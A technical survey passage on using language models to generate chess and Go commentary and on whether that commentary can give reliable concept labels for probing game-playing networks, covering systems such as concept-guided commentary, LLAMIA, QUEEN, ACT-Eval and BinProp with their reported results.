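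The planning comments are generated from moves the network predicts, but the generator learned its wording from GameKnot players who were explaining their own intentions. If a player wrote that a rook move prepared an attack on the c-pawn, the generator learned to associate that sentence with the network's predicted continuation, which might not involve the c-pawn.

Joint training also makes this network a poor subject for probing. The comments helped shape its activations, so if a probe detected the concept of pressure in those activations, the network might have learned it from the comments rather than from playing chess.

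*Improving Chess Commentaries by Combining Language Models with Symbolic Reasoning Engines* (Lee, Wu and colleagues, 2022) gives a chess engine's judgments to BART, a language model pretrained on ordinary text. According to Kim and colleagues, the system sorts moves into fixed categories, from excellent to blunder. These categories should help it praise the right moves, but like an engine's score, they don't explain why a move is good.

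### Concept-guided commentary

Kim and colleagues, whose five raters provided some of the agreement figures in the previous section, put a set of probes between the engine and the language model. Their method has five steps:

1. Stockfish 8 scores 200,000 Lichess positions on 21 concepts, including mobility, space and the safety of each king.
2. For each concept, the researchers label the top 5% of positions as positive and the bottom 5% as negative. This gives 20,000 examples, and they discard the other 90%.
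3. They run the examples through Leela Chess Zero and record its activations at layer 40, the last layer before it computes its move preferences and evaluation. A linear classifier learns to separate the positives from the negatives, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector.
4. To explain a move, they calculate how much it changes each concept's score: change = v · z(after) − v · z(before), where v is the concept vector and z is the list of activations.
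5. GPT-4o receives the concepts that changed most, the engine's evaluation, some worked examples, and a list of all attacks on the opponent's pieces. It reasons step by step and then writes the comment.

The classifiers' average accuracy on test positions was 0.91. It was lowest for White's queens, at 0.74, and about 1.00 for space and White's rooks. But these test positions are easy to classify because each is at an extreme of Stockfish's scale. A single move rarely takes a position from the bottom 5% to the top 5%, so the accuracy figures don't show how well the probes detect the small changes that the comments depend on. Ranking the changes also assumes that scores for different concepts are on the same scale, so that a change of 0.5 in king safety matters as much as a change of 0.5 in passed pawns.

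In one example, Black moves the queen to d3. The probes select the concepts "pawns", "Black's passed pawns" and "White's king safety". GPT-4o writes that the move supports the advance of the passed pawn on c3, which fits these concepts. It then adds, "It also keeps pressure on White's position, maintaining the initiative."

Neither pressure nor the initiative is among the 21 concepts, so no probe could have detected them. GPT-4o also wrote "maintaining pressure" about the same move when it was given no concepts or engine evaluation. A keyword search would mark this position as a positive example of both concepts, although the system measured neither. The comment could still be right, but it would be based on GPT-4o's own judgment or its habit of writing that way.

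### What the raters found

The five raters judged comments on 50 moves from GameKnot games. They rated correctness on a three-point scale and the other qualities on a five-point scale. Kim and colleagues converted the ratings to scores between 0 and 1.

| Source of the comment | Correctness | Relevance | Completeness | Words per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GameKnot players | 0.62 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 15.6 |
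| System from Jhamtani and colleagues | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.15 | 8.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.49 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4o with engine evaluation and concepts | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.59 | 28.5 |

A correctness score of 0.60 is not the share of comments that were correct, since raters could also produce it by calling 40% correct, 40% partly correct and 20% wrong. The top three scores are too close to rank the systems, and the oldest system scored highest partly because its comments contained very little information. For example, its comment on the queen move to d3 was that Black moves the queen to a safe square.

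Kim and colleagues describe the correctness of their generated comments as human-level. That is fair for this comparison, but forum members wrote the human comments, which are often careless. A strong teacher's comments would be a harder standard to match.

The engine's evaluation alone raised GPT-4o's correctness by 0.07, and the full method added another 0.17. The concepts may not account for all of that 0.17, because the full method also includes the list of attacks, which Kim and colleagues added to stop GPT-4o from mentioning pieces that aren't there. They don't mention such a list when they describe the two simpler versions.

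The raters also recorded why comments were wrong.

| Type of error | GPT-4o alone | With engine evaluation | With evaluation and concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal move or missing piece | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Immediate or tactical advantage | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.26 |
| Long-term or positional advantage | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Evaluation of the move or position | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.34 |

The method made simple and tactical errors much less common but had no clear effect on positional ones. This is discouraging for labeling strategic concepts, because a false claim about pressure would probably count as a positional error.

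The study used versions of GPT-4o from July to October 2024, and language models have become much better at chess since then. The positional errors may be less common now, but the study has no data on later models.

### Circular labels

A researcher might extract the label "king safety" from this commentary and train a probe on it. That label would be a noisy copy of a number that Stockfish 8 could have supplied directly, because the concept vector approximates Stockfish 8's definition of king safety and GPT-4o turns the vector's output into words.

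Copying the concept vector's answer into text makes the label less accurate. Suppose the vector matches Stockfish on 90% of positions, and the text conveys the vector's answer correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the label matches Stockfish on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% of positions. McGrath and colleagues avoided these losses by using Stockfish 8's functions as their concepts.

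The generated commentary is fluent and uses players' terms, so the circularity is easy to miss. A researcher might conclude that a network represents "king safety" as commentators use the term, when the result concerns quantities that Stockfish's programmers chose to count, such as the number of pieces attacking squares near the king.

Kim and colleagues left out forks, pins, doubled pawns and open files because they didn't have enough labels for them. A short program could label pins or open files, but labels for pressure are harder to get. The method needs thousands of positions labeled with pressure before it can find a concept vector for it, and the researcher hoped to get those labels from the commentary.

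Kim and colleagues acknowledge that Stockfish's own functions are more accurate than the concept vectors, but they argue for using the vectors because a strong network may contain knowledge that people haven't defined, and because the vectors may help to locate a defect in the network. The first reason doesn't apply to vectors trained on Stockfish 8's scores, since these can only approximate concepts people have already defined. The second reason is stronger. If Leela's vector and Stockfish's function score a king's safety differently, the difference may reveal something about Leela, though it could also come from an error in the probe.

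Labeling positions by hand would avoid this circularity. If strong players labeled a few thousand positions for pressure, the same method could find a concept vector and use it to label many more. Those labels would be imperfect copies of the players' judgments, as the current ones are of Stockfish's.

### Giving the language model the activations

The 21 concept scores capture almost none of the information in Leela's activations. Two systems from 2026 give the activations to the language model without naming any concepts first.

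Harini and colleagues built one of them, called LLAMIA. When its language model sends a query about a position, it receives a text report with Leela's top moves and evaluations. It also receives 32 tokens, which are lists of numbers in the format the model uses internally for words. A small network produces these tokens from the activations in Leela's second-to-last layer. The researchers first trained only this network, by having the language model name Leela's preferred move from the tokens. They then trained the network and the language model together, with rewards for good performance on several chess tasks, including commentary.

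Another version, trained for comparison, received only the text report. GPT-4o scored the commentary from both versions, using engine analysis and Agadmator's narration of the same game as references. The full system averaged 0.75 out of 1, and the text-only version averaged 0.40. GPT-4o's scores were also the training reward, so part of the 0.75 may come from learning to write commentary that GPT-4o scores highly. That can't easily explain the difference, because the text-only version was trained on the same reward. Skilled players also preferred the full system's commentary in 72% of 180 comparisons.

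The gain depends on the activations coming from the right position. When Harini and colleagues retrained the system with some of the 32 tokens taken from unrelated positions, its performance fell toward that of the text-only version, and fell further as they replaced more tokens. Tokens from a network that encodes the board but doesn't play chess also did poorly, with a commentary score of 0.29.

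So the text depends on Leela's activations, but it may not describe them accurately, because the language model has 14 billion parameters and can combine what it reads with its own knowledge of chess. Another task suggests that it does. Harini and colleagues asked systems to rank puzzles by how interesting players find them, and measured the rank correlation with players' votes, which is 1 for the same order and about 0 for a random one. A small classifier that read Leela's activations scored −0.07, the text-only language model scored 0.08, and the full system scored 0.52.

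A simple reader given the activations could not do the task, and neither could the language model without them. The language model seems to contribute much of the judgment about what people find interesting. If LLAMIA writes that Black has pressure on the c-file, Leela may represent the pressure, or it may represent only the rook and the pawn while the language model adds the idea of pressure. Researchers keep probes simple to reduce this ambiguity.

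The instructions also affect which information the language model uses from the tokens. Harini and colleagues gave the system a position with a back-rank mate, where a rook or queen checkmates a king trapped behind its own pawns, and told it to consider players of different strengths. Its attention to the tokens was concentrated on the pieces involved in the mate at a rating of 2000 but spread toward material in general at 1100, even though the activations were identical.

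### QUEEN

The second system, QUEEN, both plays and explains chess. *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) connects a language model with three billion parameters to Leela by cross-attention. Each of Leela's layers has a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares. At every other layer through most of the language model, an added component looks up the squares most relevant to the word being written and adds a weighted average of their activations to the language model's own. Unlike LLAMIA, QUEEN can draw on all of Leela's layers.

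Training had three stages. In the first, the system learned to read the board from Leela's activations by answering questions such as which pieces can give check, or which pieces attack a square after a given sequence of moves. A program generated the answers, so this stage used only concepts that follow from the rules. The system answered 96% to nearly 100% of test questions correctly, depending on the type of question.

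In the second stage, the model learned to write explanations from 8,402 examples written by GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI language model. Bhaskar and colleagues had removed examples that recommended illegal moves or mistakes, but didn't check whether words like "initiative" were used correctly.

The third stage extends a standard idea from game search to text. If V(s) is the value of a position for the player to move, then

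V(s) = max over moves m of −V(s after m),

because what is good for the opponent is bad for the player. QUEEN suggests three promising moves and explains the position after each one. If it values the three positions at −0.5, +0.2 and +1.0 for the opponent, the first move is best, and the original position is worth +0.5 to the player. Another language model, Qwen3.8-27B, merges the three explanations into one explanation of the original position. QUEEN then trains on the merged text, so that it learns to write in one step what previously took a small search. If the explanation of one of the later positions recommends a mistake, the process starts again from that position.

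Seven rounds of this raised QUEEN's estimated rating from 1782 to 2697, close to the median grandmaster's 2730 on the same Lichess scale. Each rating is rough because it comes from only 32 games, and one round lowered the estimate by about 100 points, but the overall gain is far too large to be chance. GPT-5.6-Sol, which wrote the initial examples, was rated 2071 even with much more time to reason.

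The explanations did not improve to match. GPT-5.6-Sol rated them for conceptual coherence, which covers whether terms such as "fork" and "lead in development" fit the position. QUEEN scored 2.76 out of 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro 3.30 and GPT-5.6-Sol itself 3.61. The judge may favor its own writing, but Bhaskar and colleagues acknowledge that QUEEN is weak here. They explain that the search can't teach QUEEN to describe ideas it hasn't seen, and that false claims can remain after the merging.

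In one of the paper's own examples, QUEEN's commentary describes a black knight on f8 as still on its starting square, but Black's knights start on b8 and g8. It also lists the two bishops as a feature of Black's position, though White has two as well. The recommended move, Qc2, may still be a good one. Stockfish checks the moves in every training round, but nothing checks the descriptions, so it isn't surprising that only the moves became reliable.

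### A version with Stockfish's vocabulary

Bhaskar and colleagues also trained a version of QUEEN that didn't learn from GPT-5.6-Sol. A program wrote its initial explanations from templates. For each move, the program calculated the changes in features from Stockfish's older, hand-written evaluation, including mobility, king safety, threats, space and initiative, and described up to three of the largest. After three rounds, this version reached 2497, compared with 2346 for the original.

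The circularity here is even more direct than in concept-guided commentary. If one of these initial explanations mentions the initiative, a term with that name in Stockfish's code changed by a large amount, so a researcher could get the same label by running the code.

The initial explanations also combine two different evaluators. Stockfish's neural network scores the positions that determine which move is best, but the wording comes from the hand-written features. Suppose a rook move gets the best score from the neural network because of a tactic six moves later, while the largest change in the hand-written features is in mobility. The generated explanation will be that the rook gains more scope, which may be true but isn't why the move scored best.

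### Describing a tree of moves

*Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* uses a language model to turn a tree of moves from Stockfish 16 into a written plan, without probes or activations. The tree contains the engine's best move in each position and the opponent's three best replies, so a puzzle with three moves for the player and two for the opponent has 3 × 3 = 9 lines of play.

To test the plan, another player, either a person or a language model, reads its description and tries to solve the puzzle. After each of the player's moves, the testers try three replies by the opponent and continue with the one the player handles worst. The score is the player's chance of winning at the end. It measures whether the text conveys the engine's moves, so a fluent but empty description should score no better than no description.

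OpenAI's o3 model averaged 0.62 over 100 puzzles without help, 0.81 with a description it had written from the tree, and 0.85 with the raw tree, so the description lost some information. Giving the model only the names of the relevant concepts, such as "fork", did not improve its score (0.61).

Descriptions that o3 wrote when given only concepts raised the score of a weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, from 0.20 to 0.48. When the researchers read the descriptions, they found that o3 had added specific moves from its own knowledge of chess. GPT-4o's remark about pressure had the same problem, but o3's additions were useful.

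The method could help label plans, because the search tree records the moves the engine would play next. But a researcher could label the tree directly. For example, a program can check whether the engine brings both rooks to the c-file in most lines, which avoids the errors that a written description introduces. The generated text would be more useful for naming plans that nobody has thought to write a check for.

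### Reasons and plausible accounts

The table below shows what each system gives its text generator and where its strategic vocabulary comes from.

| System | What the text generator receives | Source of the strategic terms |
|---|---|---|
| *Automated Chess Commentator Powered by Neural Chess Engine* | Activations, winning rates and predicted moves | GameKnot comments |
| Lee and colleagues | An engine's judgment of the move | Human comments and BART's earlier training |
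| Kim and colleagues | Engine evaluation and probe outputs | Stockfish 8 and GPT-4o |
| LLAMIA, from Harini and colleagues | Engine report and activations | Human commentary and the language model |
| QUEEN, from Bhaskar and colleagues | Activations | GPT-5.6-Sol, or Stockfish's features in the other version |
| *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language* | A tree of moves | The language model |

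A comment gives a network's reason for a move only if the network would have been less inclined to make the move without it. Suppose a comment explains a rook move by pressure on the c-file, and v is a concept vector for pressure. A researcher could remove that direction from the activations,

z′ = z − ((v · z) / (v · v)) v,

and let the network finish its calculation. If the probability of the rook move falls from 60% to 20%, and removing other directions of similar size has little effect, then pressure contributed to the choice. If the probability stays at 60%, the comment is at best a true remark about the position. Nobody appears to have tested any of these systems in this way.

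Concept-guided comments describe how a move changed Leela's representation of the position, which is different from why anyone played it. The moves in the human study came from GameKnot players, and Leela might not have chosen many of them. If a player moves a rook from a8 to c8 because a bishop is attacking it, the largest change may be in mobility, and the comment will then present mobility as the point of the move.

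QUEEN explains moves that it chooses itself, and it writes the analysis before naming the move, so the analysis could influence the choice. Its training examples, however, contain text that supports a move already chosen. The numerical values determine that move, and the merging instructions forbid Qwen3.8-27B to choose another, even if the written explanations make another sound better.

QUEEN's explanations can't simply be read as Leela's reasons either. Bhaskar and colleagues tested QUEEN on 1,000 positions with at least five good moves, and it chose a different move from Leela in 538 of them. They take this as evidence that QUEEN doesn't just copy Leela's choice and invent a justification. That seems right, but it also means that in more than half of these positions, QUEEN explained a move that Leela didn't choose.

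A plausible account can still provide a good label. If Black has pressure on the c-file, the label is correct whether or not the pressure influenced anyone's move. Text that depends closely on a network even has a disadvantage for testing that network. Suppose someone picks a random direction in Leela's activations, calls it "pressure", and has a language model mention pressure whenever a position scores highly in that direction. A new probe on the same layer would predict the mentions very well, although they would not match what chess players mean by pressure. To avoid this, the labels for testing Leela would have to come from another network or from people.

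## How accurate generated commentary is, and whether it can supply labels

A generated comment makes a good label only if it is true, and language models often get the positions of the pieces wrong. In October 2025, *ChessQA* tested 15 models without access to an engine on chess questions. The best, OpenAI's GPT-5 with extended reasoning, answered 97% of the questions about basic rules correctly. But it got only 40% right when choosing an engine's evaluation of a position from five options, where guessing would give 20%. Some of its mistakes came from inventing pieces or putting a knight on the wrong square, and overall results improved significantly when the question listed every piece on the board.

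Commentary is harder to test than multiple-choice answers because a paragraph can mix true and false statements.

### Checking each claim with chess tools

In August 2026, Hebbar and colleagues published ACT-Eval, the evaluation system that includes the automatic checker described earlier. It covers 325 position-move pairs. Of these, 125 have a list of expert-verified claims to compare with the commentary. The other 200 use positions where people are likely to go wrong, according to Maia-2, the network that predicts human moves. Each of these positions appears once with the engine's best move and once with the mistake Maia-2 predicts.

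Six language models, including GPT-5.4 (March 2026 version) and Claude Opus 4.7 (April 2026), explained the moves as if teaching an intermediate player. Four of the models also wrote a second set of comments with access to Stockfish and to tools that list things such as legal moves and attacked squares. GPT-5.4 then judged the comments by splitting each one into claims, splitting the claims into sub-claims, and checking the sub-claims with the tools.

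| Model | Wrong sub-claims, no tools | Wrong sub-claims, with tools | Expert claims covered, no tools | Expert claims covered, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.8% | 7.5% | 58.2% | 60.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 9.2% | 44.6% | 44.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 20.8% | 13.4% | 45.3% | 58.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.7% | 14.4% | 30.1% | 57.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 44.1% | Not tested | 16.0% | Not tested |
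| Qwen3-8B | 55.5% | Not tested | 13.9% | Not tested |

Tools helped most with legality and the location of pieces. The remaining errors were mainly tactical, such as claiming threats that don't work or calling sequences forced when they aren't. So a model with tools may label pins fairly reliably but threats less reliably, though a short program can label pins anyway.

The tools also let the models recognize bad moves. Of 265 moves, 41 were bad. Without tools, GPT-5.4 called 39 moves bad but was right about only five. With tools, it found all 41 and wrongly called two others bad. This mostly shows that GPT-5.4 can report an engine's verdict, which a researcher could take directly from the engine.

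Tools improved the accuracy of whole claims much less than that of their sub-claims. A claim counts as correct only if all its sub-claims are correct, and by this standard GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 53.9% to 59.4% with tools, possibly because it included more in each claim when it had more facts available.

Low coverage means omitted mentions, and even the best commentary left out about 39% of what the experts had pointed out. Tools made no difference to GPT-5.4's coverage. For example, one comment on the queen check on h4 described earlier praises the move, correctly says that Black's attack is decisive, and describes several plausible threats. But it never mentions that the check forces White's king to g1 or that Black then wins White's queen, so its coverage is zero.

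Some of the missing 39% may be harmless. A commentator can explain a move well using a different line of play from the expert's, but ACT-Eval gives no credit for this. The judge also scores coverage lower than people do, averaging 33% on a sample of 25 comments where two players averaged 41% and 47%. A researcher who wants labels can also ask a model directly whether each concept is present. ACT-Eval doesn't test this, but direct questions would replace omissions with explicit answers that someone could check.

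### Asking a language model for a score

Checking every claim takes many steps, so it is tempting to ask a language model to rate the whole comment. Kim and colleagues developed a method of this kind, GCC-Eval, alongside their concept-guided commentary. A language model receives the comment and an engine's evaluation, then rates the comment from 1 to 5 on relevance, completeness, clarity and fluency. The final score weights each possible rating s by the probability p(s) that the model gives it:

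score = Σ s × p(s).

If the model puts 60% on a rating of 4 and 40% on 5, the score is 4.4.

None of GCC-Eval's four ratings measures correctness. Hebbar and colleagues scored 500 comments with both GCC-Eval and ACT-Eval, and ACT-Eval marked at least half of the sub-claims as wrong in 264 of them. GCC-Eval still gave 39.8% of these 264 a relevance score of 4 or more (95% interval 34.1% to 45.8%) and 25.0% a completeness score of 4 or more. In one example, a comment scored 4.9 although two of its three main claims were false.

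The relevance result makes GCC-Eval look slightly worse than it is, because a false statement about the queen can still be relevant to a queen move. The completeness score is harder to defend, since a comment that gets the important points wrong hasn't really covered them. Either way, a researcher who used these scores to choose comments for labeling would keep many false ones.

### Errors that the judge misses

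ACT-Eval's judge is also a language model, and the results depend on which model is used. Hebbar and colleagues repeated part of the evaluation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the judge, using comments written with tools for 225 positions.

| Author of the comments | Wrong sub-claims, GPT-5.4 as judge | Wrong sub-claims, Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.5% | 3.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.5% | 12.8% |
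| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.3% | 15.3% |

The two judges rank the authors in the same order, which gives some confidence in comparisons between models. But their estimates of Gemini's error rate differ by more than a factor of two, so neither is a reliable estimate of how many labels would be wrong. Some of the difference comes from GPT-5.4 misreading correct tool output and rejecting valid claims. Gemini might also judge its own writing too leniently, although GPT-5.4 did not rank itself first.

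All four of the researchers' human players confidently marked the same 29 claims as false. The judge accepted six of these claims (21%), while the same model without tools accepted 48%.

The true share of missed errors is probably higher than 21%, because the judge accepted only 15 of the 50 claims in the sample described earlier, compared with about half of all claims on average across the main results. If the six misses all come from those 15, then 40% of the accepted claims were definitely false. If the judge had accepted half of the claims, it would have missed about 38% of the definitely false ones. This estimate is rough because it depends on so few claims.

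### Strategic claims have no error rate

The most important limit for labeling is that ACT-Eval's accuracy scores leave out purely strategic claims, which it usually drops or marks as unverifiable.

GPT-5.4's error rate of 9.2% includes mistakes about attacks and legal moves, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-5.4 is wrong about pressure. A comment could contain four correct statements about pieces and a baseless remark about the initiative, and still get a perfect score for accuracy. If a researcher kept only the comments that passed ACT-Eval, the labels for strategic concepts, which are of most interest, would still be unchecked.

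There is little reason to assume that strategic claims are as accurate as the rest of the generated commentary. Engine and probe outputs didn't reduce positional errors in the 2024 comments that Kim and colleagues tested, and ACT-Eval can't show whether newer models do better.

### Moving one stone

A language model can misapply even an exact concept. Chen and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with LoGos, the Go language model they fine-tuned on reviewers' comments with added labels and win rates. In one training example, the correct output is the term "Connect", a win rate of 1.73%, and a reviewer's advice not to give the opponent a place to threaten. The fine-tuned model therefore produces a label, an evaluation and a comment together, as a system for generating labels might.

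Two of the paired boards differ only in the position of one black stone. On the first board, Black's move puts five white stones in atari. White has to respond, so Black can then take an important point elsewhere, and the game stays roughly even. On the second board, the different position of the black stone gives the white stones an extra liberty, so the same move is not atari. White can ignore it, and Black's estimated chance of winning falls to about 3%.

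| Answer on the board with atari | Answer on the board without atari | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Atari | Atari | 58.1% |
| Not atari | Not atari | 25.8% |
| Atari | Not atari | 14.6% |
| Not atari | Atari | 1.5% |

Only the third row is correct. LoGos called 72.7% of the moves on the first boards atari and 40.4% of those on the second boards not atari. If its two answers were independent, it would get 0.727 × 0.404, or 29%, of the pairs right. It does worse because it gives the same answer to both boards in 84% of pairs. When its answers differ, both are correct about nine times in ten. LoGos seems to have learned what a likely atari looks like, but not to count liberties reliably.

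It was also less accurate when the threatened group was larger, recognizing 69.8% of real atari against two stones but 58.0% against five or more.

LoGos was more likely to prefer a move when it had called the move atari, even when the label was wrong. The researchers compared the win rates that LoGos predicted for the possible atari and for the important point elsewhere, and counted a preference only if one was above 50% and the other below. On the second boards, where the move is not atari and is much worse than the alternative, LoGos preferred the move in 90.8% of the counted cases where it had called the move atari and 50.0% of those where it hadn't. On separate boards with a real atari that the opponent can ignore, the figures were 73.1% and 26.3%.

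Most comparisons showed no clear preference, because LoGos often predicted a win rate close to 0% or 100% for both moves. The percentages for the second boards therefore come from only about 65 and 22 cases, and the other two from about 26 and 19. Chen and colleagues warn that they tested a single model and that the link may not be causal. If the link holds more widely, a false "atari" label would often come with an evaluation that wrongly rates the move as good. A researcher who checked the labels against the model's own evaluations would then find that they agreed, even though both were wrong.

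### Scoring concepts as programs

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, also from October 2026, avoids ambiguous text by expressing each concept as a short program. Its method, BinProp, asks a language model to write 100 of these programs, one at a time. After each attempt, it runs the program on 100,000 positions where the side to move is ahead by 1.25 to 2.5 pawns and 100,000 where it is behind by the same amount. It then calculates

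Δ = P(true | winning) − P(true | losing)

and discards the program if Δ is not above 0.01. It also removes programs that overlap too much with a better one.

To explain a move, BinProp searches for programs that return true on four positions reached after the good move and false on four after a weaker one. The selected programs then run on 24 new positions: eight that follow the good move, eight that follow the weaker one, and eight of the "nearby negatives" described earlier. A program's score is its lowest accuracy across these three groups. For example, a program that is right on seven, six and two positions in the three groups scores 2/8, or 0.25.

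The study tested eight language models, all released in 2026. BinProp raised every model's average score, although for DeepSeek-V4-Pro the gain could be due to chance. Anthropic's Fable 5 improved the most, from 0.031 when it wrote programs just for the position at hand to 0.296 with BinProp. Many of the simpler programs only described the board, such as one that checked whether White's queen was on d1 and Black's on a5.

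Concept-guided commentary scored 0.051, with Fable 5 as the writer. The test is harsh for a method designed to comment on one move. Fable 5 had to translate each comment into programs, and a comment scored zero if none of its programs passed two checks on the translation. The low score means that the ideas in the comments didn't transfer well to new positions, not that 95% of the comments were false.

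The scores are also lower than you might expect from guessing. A program that answered at random would average about 0.35, because it would be right about half the time in each group and the lowest of three such results is usually not far below half. Real programs can do worse because the positions come from the same game and look alike, so a program that is wrong about one is often wrong about the whole group. Part of BinProp's improvement could therefore come from programs whose answers vary more from position to position.

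There is some evidence that the scores measure more than this. The researchers used sets of ten programs to predict which of two continuations Stockfish preferred. Sets with higher average scores agreed with Stockfish more often (correlation 0.66).

The study's 15 titled players chose between explanations from BinProp and from direct prompting. They preferred BinProp's in 59.9% of 232 choices, but the 95% interval runs from 48.5% to 70.9%, so the result is consistent with no preference. On questions where the players were unanimous, the figure was 74.6%, with an interval of 48.4% to 94.7%. The players didn't judge whether an explanation used words like "initiative" the way they would.

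### Does a program for winning capture the initiative?

The programs that BinProp found are public, so anyone can see how they define these terms. The table shows some whose names or descriptions include "initiative" or "pressure". The last column is Δ in percentage points.

| Model | Term | What the program tests | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | Initiative | The side to move has more safe checks than the opponent would have | 4.6 |
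| GLM-5.2 | Initiative | The side to move has fewer knights and bishops still on the back rank | 5.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | Initiative | Material is close, and there is a concrete plus such as a strong knight or an advanced passed pawn | 3.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Pressure | The side to move attacks at least two more squares next to the enemy king than the opponent does | 12.0 |
| Opus 5 | Pressure | The side to move puts more pressure on weak pawns and is not behind in material | 8.6 |

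GLM-5.2 could label a player who has developed every piece but threatens nothing as having the initiative, while Opus 5 does not. Each program applies its definition consistently, but a researcher has to choose one, and the choice is as arbitrary as using Stockfish 8's definition of king safety.

BinProp chooses programs that separate winning positions from losing ones, so it can reject a correct definition. Suppose a perfect program for the initiative returns true in 30% of winning positions and 30% of losing ones. Its Δ is zero, so BinProp discards it. The initiative probably does help, which would put Δ above zero, but the example shows that Δ doesn't measure how well a program fits the term.

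Now suppose the model adds the condition that the side to move isn't behind in material. According to one of the discovered programs, the side to move is ahead in material in 61.5% of the winning positions and 5.5% of the losing ones. If the figures for being behind are the reverse, and material is unrelated to the initiative, the new program returns true in about 28% of winning positions and 12% of losing ones. BinProp would keep it, with a Δ of about 17 points. But the program would be wrong about every player who had sacrificed a pawn for the initiative, which is one of the most common ways to get it. Several of the real programs contain a condition like this.

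The discovery stage also leaves out positions where neither side leads by at least 1.25 pawns, so it doesn't test whether a program works in balanced positions, where players often talk about pressure.

Players use "initiative" and "pressure" for things that are good to have, which is a point in BinProp's favor. If a proposed definition applied no more often in winning positions than in others, after accounting for material, that would be a reason to doubt it. A link with winning is useful evidence, but only positions labeled by players can settle whether a definition is right.

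The same method found programs for Go, where Fable 5's score rose from 0.159 to 0.314. Some of these programs are close to established concepts, such as one from GPT-5.6 Sol that compares exact counts of each side's stones in groups with only one or two liberties, a measure related to atari. Others estimate territory from nearby stones, which matches how players judge territory much more loosely.

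### Generated labels compared with human labels

Kim and colleagues have made the most direct comparison of human and generated comments so far. Their raters found human forum comments and generated concept-guided comments about equally correct, but the generated ones much more complete. ACT-Eval compared generated comments with an expert's claims but didn't report an error rate for human comments.

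Having an answer for every position can outweigh many errors. Suppose 200 of 1,000 positions contain a concept. As in an earlier example, human commentators mention it in 14% of those positions and falsely mention it in 2% of the others. About 36% of the positive labels and 18% of the negative labels are then wrong. If a probe has a true ROC AUC of 0.95 and the errors are random, its measured ROC AUC is 0.71.

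A model that answers yes for 80% of the positions with the concept and no for 90% of those without it would do better than a keyword search on human comments. A third of its positive labels would be wrong, but only 5% of its negative ones, and the measured score would be 0.78. So generated labels don't have to be very accurate to beat the keyword search, but their errors do have to be close to random. The error rates in this example are invented because nobody has measured them for strategic concepts.

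Generated commentary also uses more uniform terms and, if the prompt leaves out the result, has less hindsight bias. If a famous game was in the model's training data, its result might still influence the commentary.

However, including an engine's evaluation in the prompt can have much the same effect as including the result. Suppose one side is clearly better in 300 of 1,000 positions, and has pressure in 100 of those and 100 of the other 700. A language model given the evaluation writes "pressure" for 90% of the 300 positions and 10% of the 700, regardless of whether there is any. A probe that detects only whether the side is clearly better would score 0.87 on these labels but 0.625 on correct ones.

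This error is more dangerous than most omissions in human commentary. Labels that follow the engine's evaluation can make a probe look much better than it is, whereas random omissions make it look worse, so a researcher may credit a network with a concept it lacks. Adding labels from more models won't help if the models all receive the same evaluation.

False generated comments are also hard to spot by reading alone. A careless GameKnot comment often looks careless, but GPT-5.4 writes equally well about a threat that exists and one that doesn't. A reviewer has to check each sampled comment against the position on a board, and if the comment is about pressure, they first have to decide what "pressure" means.

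To reduce the engine's influence, researchers could give the language model tools that report pieces, legal moves and attacks, but none that evaluate which side is better. The model might then be less likely to write "pressure" whenever one side is ahead, and might keep most of the improvement in factual accuracy. Hebbar and colleagues compared models with the full set of tools and with none, so their results don't show how much of the improvement came from the engine's evaluation.
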